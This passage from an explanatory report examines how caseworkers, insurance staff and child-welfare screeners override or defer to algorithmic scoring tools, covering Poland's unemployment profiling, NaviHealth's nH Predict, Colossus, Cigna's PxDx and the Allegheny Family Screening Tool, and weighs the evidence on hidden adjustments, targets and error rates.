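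Clients also gave conditional answers. Someone might agree to work abroad if the pay were high enough, and the counsellor had to decide quickly whether to tick the box. Counsellors sometimes skipped a question because they thought they already knew the answer. A counsellor might infer from a client's past refusals of job offers that he lacked motivation, although he might have had good reasons for refusing or his situation might have changed. The client could not correct this because he could not see what the counsellor had ticked.

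When a client was homeless, the recorded answer could be very different from what the client had said. The question about obstacles to work had 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the main problem was the lack of an address, and a lack of job-search skills if she thought it was personal hygiene. Another looked for a related problem among the listed answers, such as poor health. Staff also described making sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the automated score. They could have done this by changing the profile officially or by choosing answers that would produce profile III, but only the official change would have left a record.

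A counsellor makes an unrecorded override only if she chooses answers to avoid a profile that the client's own answers would have produced. If she ticks the nearest available answer with no particular profile in mind, she is interpreting what she hears.

Suppose a client's answers add up to 63 points, which puts him in profile III. Four of those points are for registering mainly to get health insurance, and another four are for saying he would not have registered if he had other cover. The counsellor asks again, more encouragingly, and he says that he would like some training and would register anyway. His total falls to 55 and he moves to profile II. The database shows an ordinary profile II client and no change of profile. As with a repeated housing assessment, nobody can tell from the data whether his second answers were the true ones, or even whether the counsellor asked him before ticking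 them.

### Policy, organisation, professionalism and technology

In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why counsellors so rarely corrected a tool they criticised. They found that this reluctance depended on context, including policy and how the work was organised, and that counsellors also worked around the tool in invisible ways. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) developed this explanation into four groups of factors: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Earlier research had concentrated instead on the cognitive causes of automation bias.

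The ministry's policy gave counsellors the final decision, but the ministry also told them it was recording every change. The 2022 study discusses this ambiguity together with electronic surveillance, and the two probably reinforce each other. A counsellor who is unsure whether the ministry welcomes corrections will be more cautious if she knows it can see the ones she makes.

Organisational factors include managers, caseloads and money. Job centres with better results received extra funds, which they could pay to staff as bonuses. One manager told employees to use the exception that let profile I clients receive profile II services, because motivated people were more likely to find jobs afterwards. "You have to pick raisins and invest in them", the manager said. Employees who used the exception did not need to change the client's profile, but this can explain only a few of the missing overrides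 because so few people were in profile I.

Counsellors had a similar incentive to leave people in profile III, because they might meet those clients only twice a year, compared with as often as once a week for profile II. One counsellor described not having to "take care of them" as a big plus because it left her more time for people she could help. This gave her a reason to be content with the formula's result whether or not she trusted the formula.

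Professionalism concerns how counsellors understood their job, including whether they felt responsible for the decision. Niklas reports that many treated the computer's decision as final. Others used the profile as one part of a wider diagnosis, and some adjusted it to match what the client expected. They all used the same software under the same national rules, so those alone cannot explain the differences.

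Technology includes the justification box, the green warning, the fixed answers and the hidden formula. A counsellor who cannot see why a client scored 61 will struggle to explain in writing why the score is wrong, but she can change an answer without explaining anything.

Distinguishing these factors from automation bias matters when an organisation tries to encourage overrides. Training people to be more sceptical will do little to help a counsellor who already thinks the profile is wrong but has no time to write a justification. Giving her the time may not be enough if she expects the ministry to question what she writes.

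### Deference or adjustment

An override rate of 0.58% could mean that counsellors deferred to the tool, or that they had adjusted the answers beforehand and so had little left to correct.

Niklas's account of counsellors who let the computer decide is evidence of deference, as is the reluctance that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found among critical staff. The short interviews are partial evidence too, because a counsellor with 15 seconds for each question could hardly have worked out a careful case against the likely result. But she could have formed a quick impression of the client and ticked the answers that fitted it, which is faster than overriding a profile and justifying the change.

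Niklas also describes counsellors who adjusted profiles to suit clients, and the homelessness example shows that some had a result in mind before the software produced one. But counsellors could steer the result reliably only if they knew roughly how the scoring worked. The public learned the points only after the court case, so counsellors may have had to work out from experience which answers changed a client's profile.

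Together these studies are good evidence that both deference and adjustment happened. They do not show how often either occurred, because nobody counted the answers that counsellors had adjusted. The remaining 99.42% of cases also cannot be divided between just these two categories. Some of those profiles must have seemed right to the counsellor. In other cases she may have disagreed but thought that a change would make no difference, because the local job centre had no places to offer.

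An evaluator with the individual scores could check for steering. If counsellors often nudged people out of profile III, unusually many totals should fall just below 60 and unusually few just above. This test would miss counsellors who did not know the threshold. It could also give false alarms, because answers worth 7 or 8 points make the totals uneven, and clients tried to game the system too. Sitting in on interviews and comparing what clients said with what counsellors ticked would be slower but more convincing, as Koppel's study of barcode workarounds suggests.

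Even a perfect count of adjusted answers would not show whether the adjustments improved the profiles. That would require a sound measure of what each client needed, and the score was not one. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the designers had misconceived the basic variable and had fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. The ministry wanted about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. A counsellor who moved someone across a boundary was departing from a line that the ministry had drawn largely to divide up its budget, so comparing her decision with the original score can't show whether she was right about the client.

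### Silence without fear

Besides fearing blame or a ministry check, workers may say nothing because they see no point or don't know whom to tell. This has also happened at the Home Office, with a border system unrelated to IPIC.

On 2 October 2024 the Home Office replaced an older border control platform with Helios, which draws on records held by other bodies. A dedicated team had corrected errors in the old system in real time. Helios users could not amend records and had to report errors to whoever owned the original data, but the Home Office had set up no dedicated way to do so. It also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the person whose record was wrong. ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) reports that in the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to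 the old team, which could no longer act on them. The Home Office acknowledged that other staff may have reported nothing because they did not know how.

These reports concerned bad data rather than overrides, but they show what can happen to a frontline objection when nobody can act on it. In October 2025 the department introduced a temporary reporting system for border officers. By March 2026 it had logged more than 6,500 incidents, or roughly 40 to 50 a day, compared with about nine a day in the first days of Helios. Some of the later reports may concern errors officers had noticed long before, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. But the Home Office had by then removed around 5,000 incorrect records, so a large share of the reports were probably justified.

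## Insurance claims and targets for following the algorithm

Poland's labour ministry could inspect every profile a counsellor changed. NaviHealth, a company that manages rehabilitation stays for American health insurers, went further by giving its staff a numerical target for keeping those stays close to the length its software projected. The insurer UnitedHealth Group has owned NaviHealth since 2020.

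The main public evidence is four 2023 stories by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The stories drew on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees, most of them anonymous. According to Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, employees also demonstrated the software to the reporters on real patients, with the names hidden.

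### From estimate to decision

NaviHealth works for Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run versions of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. A patient leaving hospital after a stroke or fracture may need rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility, and traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days of it. NaviHealth reviews whether the patient still qualifies, and the plan stops paying if they don't.

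Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients to estimate how many days the patient will spend in the facility, how much therapy they will need and what help they will need afterwards. STAT describes a case manager entering the details of a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, including how much trouble he had eating with a spoon. Within minutes the tool estimated a stay of 17 days, which the case manager immediately doubted.

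UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing with sworn statements from company managers, describes the next steps. The case manager, a licensed nurse or therapist whom the company calls a care coordinator, uses the estimate to help set a date for reviewing the stay. On that date she collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to one of about 122 physicians, known as medical directors, who alone can deny coverage.

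A case manager who doubts the 17 days could answer the questions about the patient differently, set a later review date or approve a longer stay. She could also refer the case to a physician, who could approve it. If either of them approves more days, the actual stay will differ from the projection, so the override can at least be inferred. If she changed her answers to get the projection she wanted, the override would not be recorded.

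In theory, this arrangement favours patients, because about 1,500 care coordinators can extend a stay and only the physicians can refuse. Former employees told STAT that most of their requests for extensions failed. It is unclear why employees who could approve extensions themselves had to request them.

Rules about which cases to refer may be part of the answer. NaviHealth had such rules for prior authorisation, the approval a patient needs before entering a facility. Until November 2023, frontline reviewers could not approve most requests from permanent nursing home residents and had to send them to a physician. One current and one former employee said the physicians usually denied these requests. NaviHealth rejected that description and said the cases were complex, but said it did not know its denial rates.

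### Refused objections and tighter targets

In 2021, staff in at least two states noticed that physicians were ending payment for seriously ill patients whom case managers had marked as not ready to leave. In two of the cases they raised, the patient still needed days of intravenous antibiotics. One employee wrote in an internal exchange that she had explained such a case twice "and it was still [denied]". In response to complaints about one physician, a supervisor told staff that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

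These objections appeared in the case notes and internal messages but did not change the decisions. A NaviHealth manager later said that the company was unaware of the complaints and trained physicians to read the whole file. The staff had a fairly strong argument, since Medicare counts intravenous treatment as skilled care. But a lawyer at the Medicare Rights Center, a patients' group, cautioned that nobody could say whether the denials were unlawful without knowing all the details.

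Former employees said that managers questioned people who tried to extend stays, and suggested retraining those who did it repeatedly. Internal documents show that the company aimed to keep stays within 3% of the projected days in 2022, and within less than 1% in 2023.

NaviHealth calculated the difference over a group of patients, so under a 1% limit, ten people with a combined projection of 100 days could stay 101 days in total. The case manager with the 17-day estimate had 27 patients at the time. If each had the same projection, the total would be 459 days, and a 1% limit would allow fewer than five extra days for the whole group. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other care providers, told a Senate inquiry about a patient with a projection of 13.2 days who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. Those 16 days would be more than three times the group's allowance,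 and would exceed a 3% limit as well.

The 2023 target also counted "short stays", in which a patient chose to recover at home or soon returned to hospital. Presumably these could offset longer stays, so a patient who deteriorated and went back to hospital would have made the target easier for his case manager to meet.

Even with a perfect forecasting tool, the 1% target would not be a fair test of one person's work. Suppose actual stays typically differ from an accurate projection by eight days in either direction. The total for 27 patients would then typically be off by about 42 days, or 9%, by chance alone. Across a whole company, these differences nearly cancel out, and a NaviHealth spokesperson said the target was based on company-wide data. But the target also appeared in one case manager's written goals, and a presentation to a larger group tracked each month's results against it.

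The case managers in that presentation met the target early in 2023 and rose above it in the summer. Patients' appeals also lengthened stays, adding tens of thousands of days in the first months of the year, according to figures a supervisor showed staff. The rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the case managers had begun to override the tool more often.

### What the evidence supports

The evidence for the various claims about NaviHealth differs in strength, and the company disputes most of what people infer from it.

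| Claim | Support | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Case managers had a target of 3% in 2022 and under 1% in 2023 | Internal documents | The target was one of several measures and used company-wide data |
| Physicians refused longer stays that staff had recommended in 2021 | Internal messages and former employees | It did not know of the complaints about antibiotics |
| Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal | Former employees, and an allegation in the lawsuit | It judges performance on many factors |
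| The tool decided coverage in place of physicians | An allegation that no court has ruled on | Only physicians deny coverage, and they apply Medicare's criteria |

Amber Lynch, a former case manager who spoke under her own name, said that NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the goal for length of stay. She had also missed deadlines for filing documents, which she blamed on her caseload. Her dismissal is therefore evidence that the length-of-stay target mattered, but it doesn't show that missing the target was the decisive reason.

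Not every override that staff wanted would have been right under Medicare's rules. Lynch described a man recovering from knee surgery who could not yet climb the stairs at home. A manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down on his bottom. Lynch thought this was humiliating and unsafe, but also said that the rules didn't seem to support a longer stay. Several former employees found nH Predict useful and objected only to how managers applied it. One liked the aim of getting people home sooner, where the risk of infection is lower.

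The case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, is hard to reconcile with the company's consistent description of the tool as a guide for planning care and not a means of deciding coverage. In 2019, nH Predict projected that she would stay 16.6 days, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. Two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director cited the projection in arguing that she no longer qualified. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

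UnitedHealth Group says that medical directors make such decisions without relying on nH Predict. Walter's denial came before UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth, and a doctor can cite a number without relying on it, much as Judge Hall cited risk scores. But nobody could tell from her file whether the doctor had relied on the number or only cited it. The company also acknowledges that from 2019 to May 2023 reviewers ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for nursing care to a physician for prior authorisation, but it says the physicians never relied on these reports to deny care.

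### A 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The best-known figure about nH Predict, an alleged "90% error rate", is unproven. In the *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs alleged that the company knew the tool had this error rate. They based the figure on a claim that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. They made that claim "upon information and belief", meaning they expected to find proof but did not yet have it. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

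If both figures were right, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180, or 0.18% of all denials. The appeals would provide no direct evidence about the other 99,800, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere between 0.18% and 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate too high an estimate for all denials. But many people with good cases are too ill to appeal or don't know how.

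A denial is also different from the tool's output. nH Predict estimates days of care, so measuring its error would require comparing its projections with the care patients needed, including patients whose stays were not cut short. A judge may reverse a denial because the insurer applied the wrong rule or gave poor reasons, even if the projection was good. One patient can also account for several reversals. Gloria Bent told STAT that she won two appeals over her husband's stay in July 2022 and lost a third a few days later.

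The 0.2% appeal rate must also be far too low for decisions to end rehabilitation services. The plaintiffs took it from an analysis of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mostly cover people too young for Medicare. In 2022, Medicare's contractors counted more than 227,000 fast-track appeals against Medicare Advantage plans that had ended these services. If those were 0.2% of the total, the plans would have ended services about 113 million times that year, in a programme with roughly 31 million members.

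Potter (2026) noted in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that in September 2026 social media posts were still presenting the 90% figure as breaking news.

*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) cites a more useful figure from an October 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. NaviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealth in July 2019, so the timing fits the plaintiffs' argument. But NaviHealth brought its own physicians, training and referral rules along with nH Predict, and the increase can't be attributed to any one of them.

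### The Lokken lawsuit

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. His plan paid for nursing home care from 1 to 20 July and then stopped, on the grounds that more days were not medically necessary. He had been in physical therapy for about two and a half weeks. His family appealed to the insurer and lost.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. The two that remain, both contract claims, depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make its decisions. A court could therefore decide the case without determining how accurate nH Predict is.

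The plaintiffs then asked for internal documents. UnitedHealth argued that case managers' performance measures were irrelevant because case managers cannot deny coverage. But case managers refer cases to physicians, who alone can deny it. If a target discourages a case manager from approving more days, she will refer more patients to physicians.

Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled in an *Order* dated 9 March 2026 that documents about care coordinators were "directly relevant". UnitedHealth had to hand over the performance, pay and disciplinary records of its care coordinators and medical directors back to November 2017. It also had to produce documents on how it developed and used nH Predict, on government investigations and on its internal AI Review Board. It did not have to disclose the tool's source code, rules or data. An outside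 expert could learn from this material what managers told staff to do, but could not test the tool's projections.

The disciplinary records may contain little detail. UnitedHealth Group told the court that managers' notes are not part of an employee's personnel record, which generally leaves out informal reprimands. Dismissals appear as short codes, which might be only "voluntary" or "involuntary". If a supervisor warned a case manager in conversation to stop extending stays, the warning would probably not be in the file.

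UnitedHealth could not meet the first deadline of 30 March and blamed the volume of data and the age of some records, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. In May, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class action status and set the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027, in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*. In September she told both sides to propose extensions, so those dates may slip. UnitedHealth Group denies nearly all the allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed that month, and points out that the court has not certified a class.

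### Colossus and the value of an injury

Car insurers faced a dispute about adjusters and software more than a decade earlier. A program called Colossus estimates what an injury claim is worth. An adjuster reads the medical records and enters codes for the injuries, the treatment and any lasting effects. The program converts these codes into severity points, and then converts the points into a range of dollar amounts using values set by the insurer. Insurers base these values largely on their own past settlements, and call setting them "tuning". Once the program has produced a range, the adjuster negotiates with the injured person or a lawyer.

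The adjuster can depart from the software at two points. When she codes the records, she decides whether a complaint of dizziness counts as a separate symptom, which can change the settlement range. When she negotiates, she can settle outside that range. An experienced adjuster usually has authority to agree larger sums and remembers similar cases, so she can treat the range as one estimate among several. A new adjuster has few cases to compare and is more likely to need a supervisor's approval to settle above the range.

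State insurance regulators examined how Allstate, one of the largest American car insurers, used Colossus. Under an October 2010 agreement, the company paid $10 million to 45 states and promised not to require adjusters to settle at the Colossus value or reward them for doing so. NaviHealth's later target was roughly what Allstate had promised to avoid, but it applied to days of care rather than money.

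The regulators criticised how Allstate had managed and tuned the software but found no systemic underpayment of claims. The Consumer Federation of America still argued in *Low Ball* (2012) that insurers could manipulate such programs to underpay injury claims broadly, for instance by leaving expensive settlements out of the data used for tuning.

Both could be right, depending on what the regulators compared the payments with. If they checked settlements against Colossus's recommendations or Allstate's earlier payments, low tuning would have been hard to detect, because every adjuster who followed the software would look consistent. The federation showed how an insurer could lower payments but did not prove that Allstate did. The promise about rewards gives an adjuster more freedom on a single claim, but she cannot correct a range that is too low for everyone if she has no other guide to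 what the injuries are worth.

### PxDx and review without reading

Doctors at the health insurer Cigna allegedly denied claims without reviewing them. Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks whether a test or treatment matches the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. Claims that don't match go to a company doctor to reject. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor described approving the denials in batches of 50 without opening the files.

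Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx sped up payment for routine procedures and that the reviews took place after patients had received care, so the company was not refusing treatment. Patients have since sued Cigna in California.

If ProPublica's account is right, a log of these cases would show doctors agreeing with the software almost every time. NaviHealth's figures would show similar agreement if every case manager met the target, but for a different reason. A NaviHealth case manager might know the patient and disagree with the algorithm but follow it anyway, whereas a Cigna doctor who never opened the file had no basis for disagreeing. Removing a target or a penalty would not have helped at Cigna unless the doctor also had time and a reason to read the file.

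### Quiet departures from the software

Very little direct evidence shows that insurance staff secretly work around their software. Nobody appears to have observed adjusters at work as Koppel's team observed nurses. The NaviHealth employees who spoke to STAT described asking openly for longer stays and being refused. They did not describe changing a patient's answers to get a better projection.

That is weak evidence that it never happens. Claim files hold private medical information, and insurers treat the software as a trade secret, so outside researchers can rarely compare what a patient could do with what the case manager entered. Most employees who talked to reporters did so anonymously because they feared professional or legal consequences. Someone who had entered false answers would risk more by talking, since she would be admitting to misconduct and perhaps exposing her patients to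 a new review.

A target for matching the software also makes secret changes more attractive. If a case manager approves five days more than nH Predict projected, her figures get worse. If she instead reports that the patient needs more help with eating and walking, the projection may lengthen, and he can stay the extra days while she remains within 1% of it. The performance records that the court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce would then suggest that she followed the algorithm.

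## When overrides catch the system's errors

A NaviHealth case manager who got a patient five extra days might have been correcting a bad projection or overriding an accurate one. Overrides reduce an organisation's errors only if workers correct more outputs than they make wrong.

The arithmetic is simplest for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to investigate a report of child neglect. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of those wrong outputs that workers override, and *f* the share of right outputs that they override. Since there are only two options, overriding a wrong output always produces the right decision and overriding a right output always produces a wrong one. The errors that remain are the wrong outputs that workers let through and the right ones that they spoiled:

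final error rate = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without overrides, the error rate would be *e*. Overriding therefore lowers that rate only if *eh* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, meaning that more than half of all overrides are corrective.

Suppose the system is wrong 5% of the time and workers catch 60% of its mistakes. In 1,000 cases there are 50 wrong outputs, of which workers correct 30 and miss 20. If they also override 2% of the 950 right outputs, they add 19 errors, for a total of 39, or 3.9%. If they override 4% of the right outputs, they add 38 errors and the total is 58, or 5.8%, which is worse than leaving the system alone. The workers add as many errors as they remove when they override about 3.2% of the right outputs.

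Workers are equally good at spotting mistakes in both cases. The result depends so heavily on *f* because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to one. With a more accurate system, workers can override even fewer right outputs before they add more errors than they remove. If only 1% of outputs were wrong and workers still caught 60% of them, that limit would be about 0.6% of the right outputs.

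The formula also counts every error equally, which few child protection agencies would do. Failing to investigate when a child is in danger is usually worse than making an unnecessary visit, so an agency might reasonably accept more errors in total if it missed fewer children in danger.

Using the formula requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and usually nobody does. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is a rare partial exception. In 2016 and 2017, its child welfare staff saw thousands of wrong risk scores because of a software fault, and researchers could later compare them with the scores the staff should have seen.

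### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Call workers and their supervisors at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending someone to investigate, or to screen it out. State law requires an investigation for some reports, including those of bodily injury or sexual abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate most others, such as reports of neglect or truancy. Since August 2016, staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them choose. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the tool draws on linked records that include earlier child welfare reports, jail bookings and publicly funded mental health care.

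The first version of the tool, which the county used until November 2018, made two predictions for each child. One was the risk that the child would be placed outside the home within two years if the county investigated. The other was the risk that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The tool converted each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the worker only the highest score in the family. If an only child scored 15 for another report and 17 for placement, the worker saw 17.

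A placement score of 18 or more also produced a "mandatory screen-in" flag. A supervisor could still screen the family out, but had to document the decision. In the tool's first full year, the county investigated only 63% of the referrals with scores in this range. It also investigated about 30% of those with the lowest scores.

Staff could not edit the score. The investigators who later visited the family never saw it, so it could not directly influence their decisions.

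### A fault that hid families' histories

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero. The tool might therefore treat a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. The county's own list of technical lessons includes a likely cause: some queries searched the tables that held completed records, while the information on a new call was still in temporary tables.

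Lost records could also raise a score. The county found that 45% of families receiving public benefits had lower scores than similar families without them, so a missing benefit record might make such a family look riskier. Other differences between original and recalculated scores arose because cases changed after the call. If staff later identified a different adult as the suspected perpetrator, the scores might not match even without a fault.

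The same three researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, published a fuller analysis in 2022, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. It covers 10,946 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017, and includes only those for which staff saw a score and could choose whether to investigate.

| Score that staff saw | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,458 | 22% |
| Too low | 5,836 | 53% |
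| Too high | 2,652 | 24% |

Most of the errors were small, and only 10% of cases were off by more than five points. The flags were much less reliable. The tool failed to display a flag for 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have had one (69%), and it wrongly flagged 41 others.

### What staff did with the wrong scores

The 2020 study compared referrals with displayed scores between 11 and 15. Staff screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the displayed one, and around 30% of the rest. The two rates would have been about the same if staff had followed the displayed scores. Investigators then accepted for services more than half of the families whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

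Fogliato and colleagues tested this more carefully with a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each factor changes the odds of a decision. They added 12,680 referrals from before the tool was introduced as a baseline. The model estimated whether staff treated wrongly scored referrals differently from correctly scored ones, adjusting for the correct score, the month, the type of allegation and the worker who handled the call, since some workers are stricter than others. A second model made the same comparison for the outcomes of investigations, counting an investigation as warranted if the county offered services to the family or reopened a closed case.

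The table shows the models' estimates as odds relative to those for a referral with the same correct score and no display error. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

| Display error | Odds of an investigation | Odds that the investigation was warranted |
|---|---|---|
| Score too low | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Score too low and flag missing | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Score too high | 1.2 | 1.2, not statistically significant |
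| Score too high and flag wrong | 2.4, not statistically significant | 0.3, not statistically significant |

Staff investigated families whose displayed scores were too low more often than correctly scored families, and those investigations were more likely to lead to services or a reopened case. Staff would have investigated these families less often if they had trusted the displayed score, and equally often if they had known the correct one. They probably recognized that these families were in more trouble than even the correct score indicated.

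When the displayed score was too high, staff investigated slightly more often than expected from the correct score. That could be automation bias, but these investigations were no less likely to be warranted, so staff may have had good reasons for them.

The two studies' findings on wrong flags are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because the studies make different comparisons. In the 2020 analysis, staff screened in 66% of all flagged referrals but only 57% of the wrongly flagged ones, which suggests that they overrode wrong flags more readily. In the later analysis, a wrong flag seemed to make an investigation more likely. A wrong flag may influence staff less than a right one but still more than no flag. Both findings are uncertain, and with only about 41 wrong flags, the margin of error on the 57% would be roughly 15 percentage points either way.

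The evidence that staff corrected the tool is therefore much better for missed risks than for false alarms. The procedure may also have made staff more likely to correct missed risks, because a supervisor had to give written reasons for rejecting a flag, but at that time nobody had to explain investigating a family with a low score.

### Reaching the right decision without noticing the error

None of this shows that staff realised the scores were wrong. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) report that a caseworker gathered information, assessed the child's safety and made a recommendation before she ran the tool. She then passed the report to a supervisor for the final decision.

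Suppose a mother has been the subject of three earlier reports, but the faulty tool counts none of them. The caseworker reads all three in the county's records and recommends an investigation. The tool then displays a score of 12 instead of 17, and the supervisor, who sees both the caseworker's report and the score, agrees with the caseworker. The supervisor might have thought the tool was broken, thought it was crude, or ignored it. The stored score and decision would be the same in each case.

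Staff as a group still took the tool into account, though. After it arrived, they investigated 77% of the referrals that deserved a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the rest, down from 61%. The share of investigations that led to services or a reopened case rose from 25% to 33%. Oddly, staff investigated referrals that deserved a flag at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that most of these families still had fairly high displayed scores, and that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general.

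Other changes complicate that before-and-after comparison. Those listed in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) include a new rule on home visits. The county had required visits for households with a child under seven and now required them only for households with a child under four. These changes matter less for the comparison between correctly and wrongly scored referrals, since both groups came in under the new rules.

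A greater difficulty is that the fault was not random. Fogliato and colleagues could predict fairly well from a referral's other data how far off its score would be. A family with a long history had more records for the tool to lose, and might also have worried staff for reasons that the score could not capture. The researchers tried to address this by checking what investigators found, but that information exists only for families that staff chose to investigate. Neither the researchers nor the county could reproduce the fault, so they could not check which earlier referrals it would have affected.

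The results are good evidence that staff did not follow the displayed score blindly. They do not give values for *h* and *f*, because a correctly calculated score can still point to the wrong decision. The county later put the first version's accuracy at 70%, meaning that if one child was later placed outside the home and another was not, the first would have had the higher score about 70% of the time. Guessing would get 50%. Staff who departed from a correctly calculated score may therefore often have been right.

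It is also unclear what counts as an override when the tool shows a score without a flag. A score of 3 suggests screening the family out and a score of 17 suggests an investigation, but a score of 12 doesn't clearly suggest either.

Researchers could infer most of the overrides in these studies because the county had kept the displayed scores. The county required written reasons only when a supervisor rejected a flag, and just 932 of the 10,946 referrals had any flag displayed. Even a complete file of those reasons would not cover the other 91% of referrals, which include nearly all the families that the system scored too low but staff decided to investigate.

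A record of the scores staff saw was essential for identifying overrides. Cheng and colleagues used recalculated scores, which suited their question about how the tool would perform alone. They report that, by those scores, supervisors screened out 21% of children with a mandatory flag. Some of those supervisors probably had nothing to override, because the fault had hidden the flag from them.

### Who found the fault

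De-Arteaga and colleagues report only that the county discovered the fault some time after it introduced the tool. In its 2019 account, the county admits that the original quality checks were inadequate and that the tool gave no automatic warning when incoming data looked unusual. Analysts had to notice such problems themselves, and the complicated design made errors slow to trace. This suggests that analysts discovered the fault, but the county does not identify who found it or what first made them suspicious.

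Staff had noticed problems with some scores. An outside firm surveyed the call workers in September 2016 and again in February 2017. Nearly three-quarters said they occasionally encountered a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they frequently did. They responded by telling a supervisor, contacting technology staff or relying on other data. The faulty scores continued until December 2017, at least ten months later.

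Some of the complaints may have had other causes. The county had fixed two problems with missing and duplicate identity numbers in November 2016. Workers also objected that the tool couldn't recognise when a family was improving, a limitation of the model that would remain even if the software worked perfectly. But more than three-quarters of the displayed scores in Fogliato's sample differed from the correct ones. If most workers noticed an inaccurate score only occasionally, they were missing nearly all of them, since few people could tell that a 14 should have been a 16.

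The tool showed workers only a score and none of the information behind it, which made it hard to tell a fault from a strange but intended result. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have detected the fault if they had seen, for example, that the tool counted no earlier reports for a family they knew had several. They also warn that workers might have trusted such a summary and stopped checking the original records, a habit that protected families from the fault.

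A 2024 research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes interviews in which staff had little idea how the tool worked. Some reran it with slightly different data to find out, and some felt the county discounted their feedback. A worker in that position could easily attribute a puzzling score to the formula and move on.

The county says the experience of call workers and supervisors revealed "some issues", and it later added a way for them to report surprising scores. Their complaints may have helped to expose the fault, but the county's account does not establish that they did. Their corrections could also have delayed its discovery. If staff kept investigating the families most at risk, the county would have had fewer bad decisions from which to learn that its scores were wrong.

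Staff objections influenced the tool's design. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain why the second version no longer predicted whether someone would report the child again. High scores on that measure could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept calling the hotline, and staff did not see such referrals as good candidates for investigation. The county also added the current allegation to the model because staff asked for it. Both changes came from objections that staff had explained, and an analyst with only the stored scores and decisions would have struggled to infer those objections.

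### The racial gap

Staff also departed from the tool in ways that affected Black and white families differently. While the fault lasted, they screened in 62% of referrals involving a Black child and 53% of the others, a gap of nine percentage points. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if the county had instead investigated the same number of referrals, choosing those with the highest displayed scores, the rates would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points. Before the tool was introduced, the rates were 68% and 59%, also a nine-point gap.

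Cheng and colleagues found a larger difference with another method. They counted children instead of referrals, used the corrected scores up to May 2018, and assumed that the tool alone would screen in every child who scored at least 15. On that assumption, the tool would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with nine for the staff's actual decisions. The tool's gap is close to its largest at a threshold of 15, but it was larger than the staff's at every threshold the researchers tried from 10 upwards.

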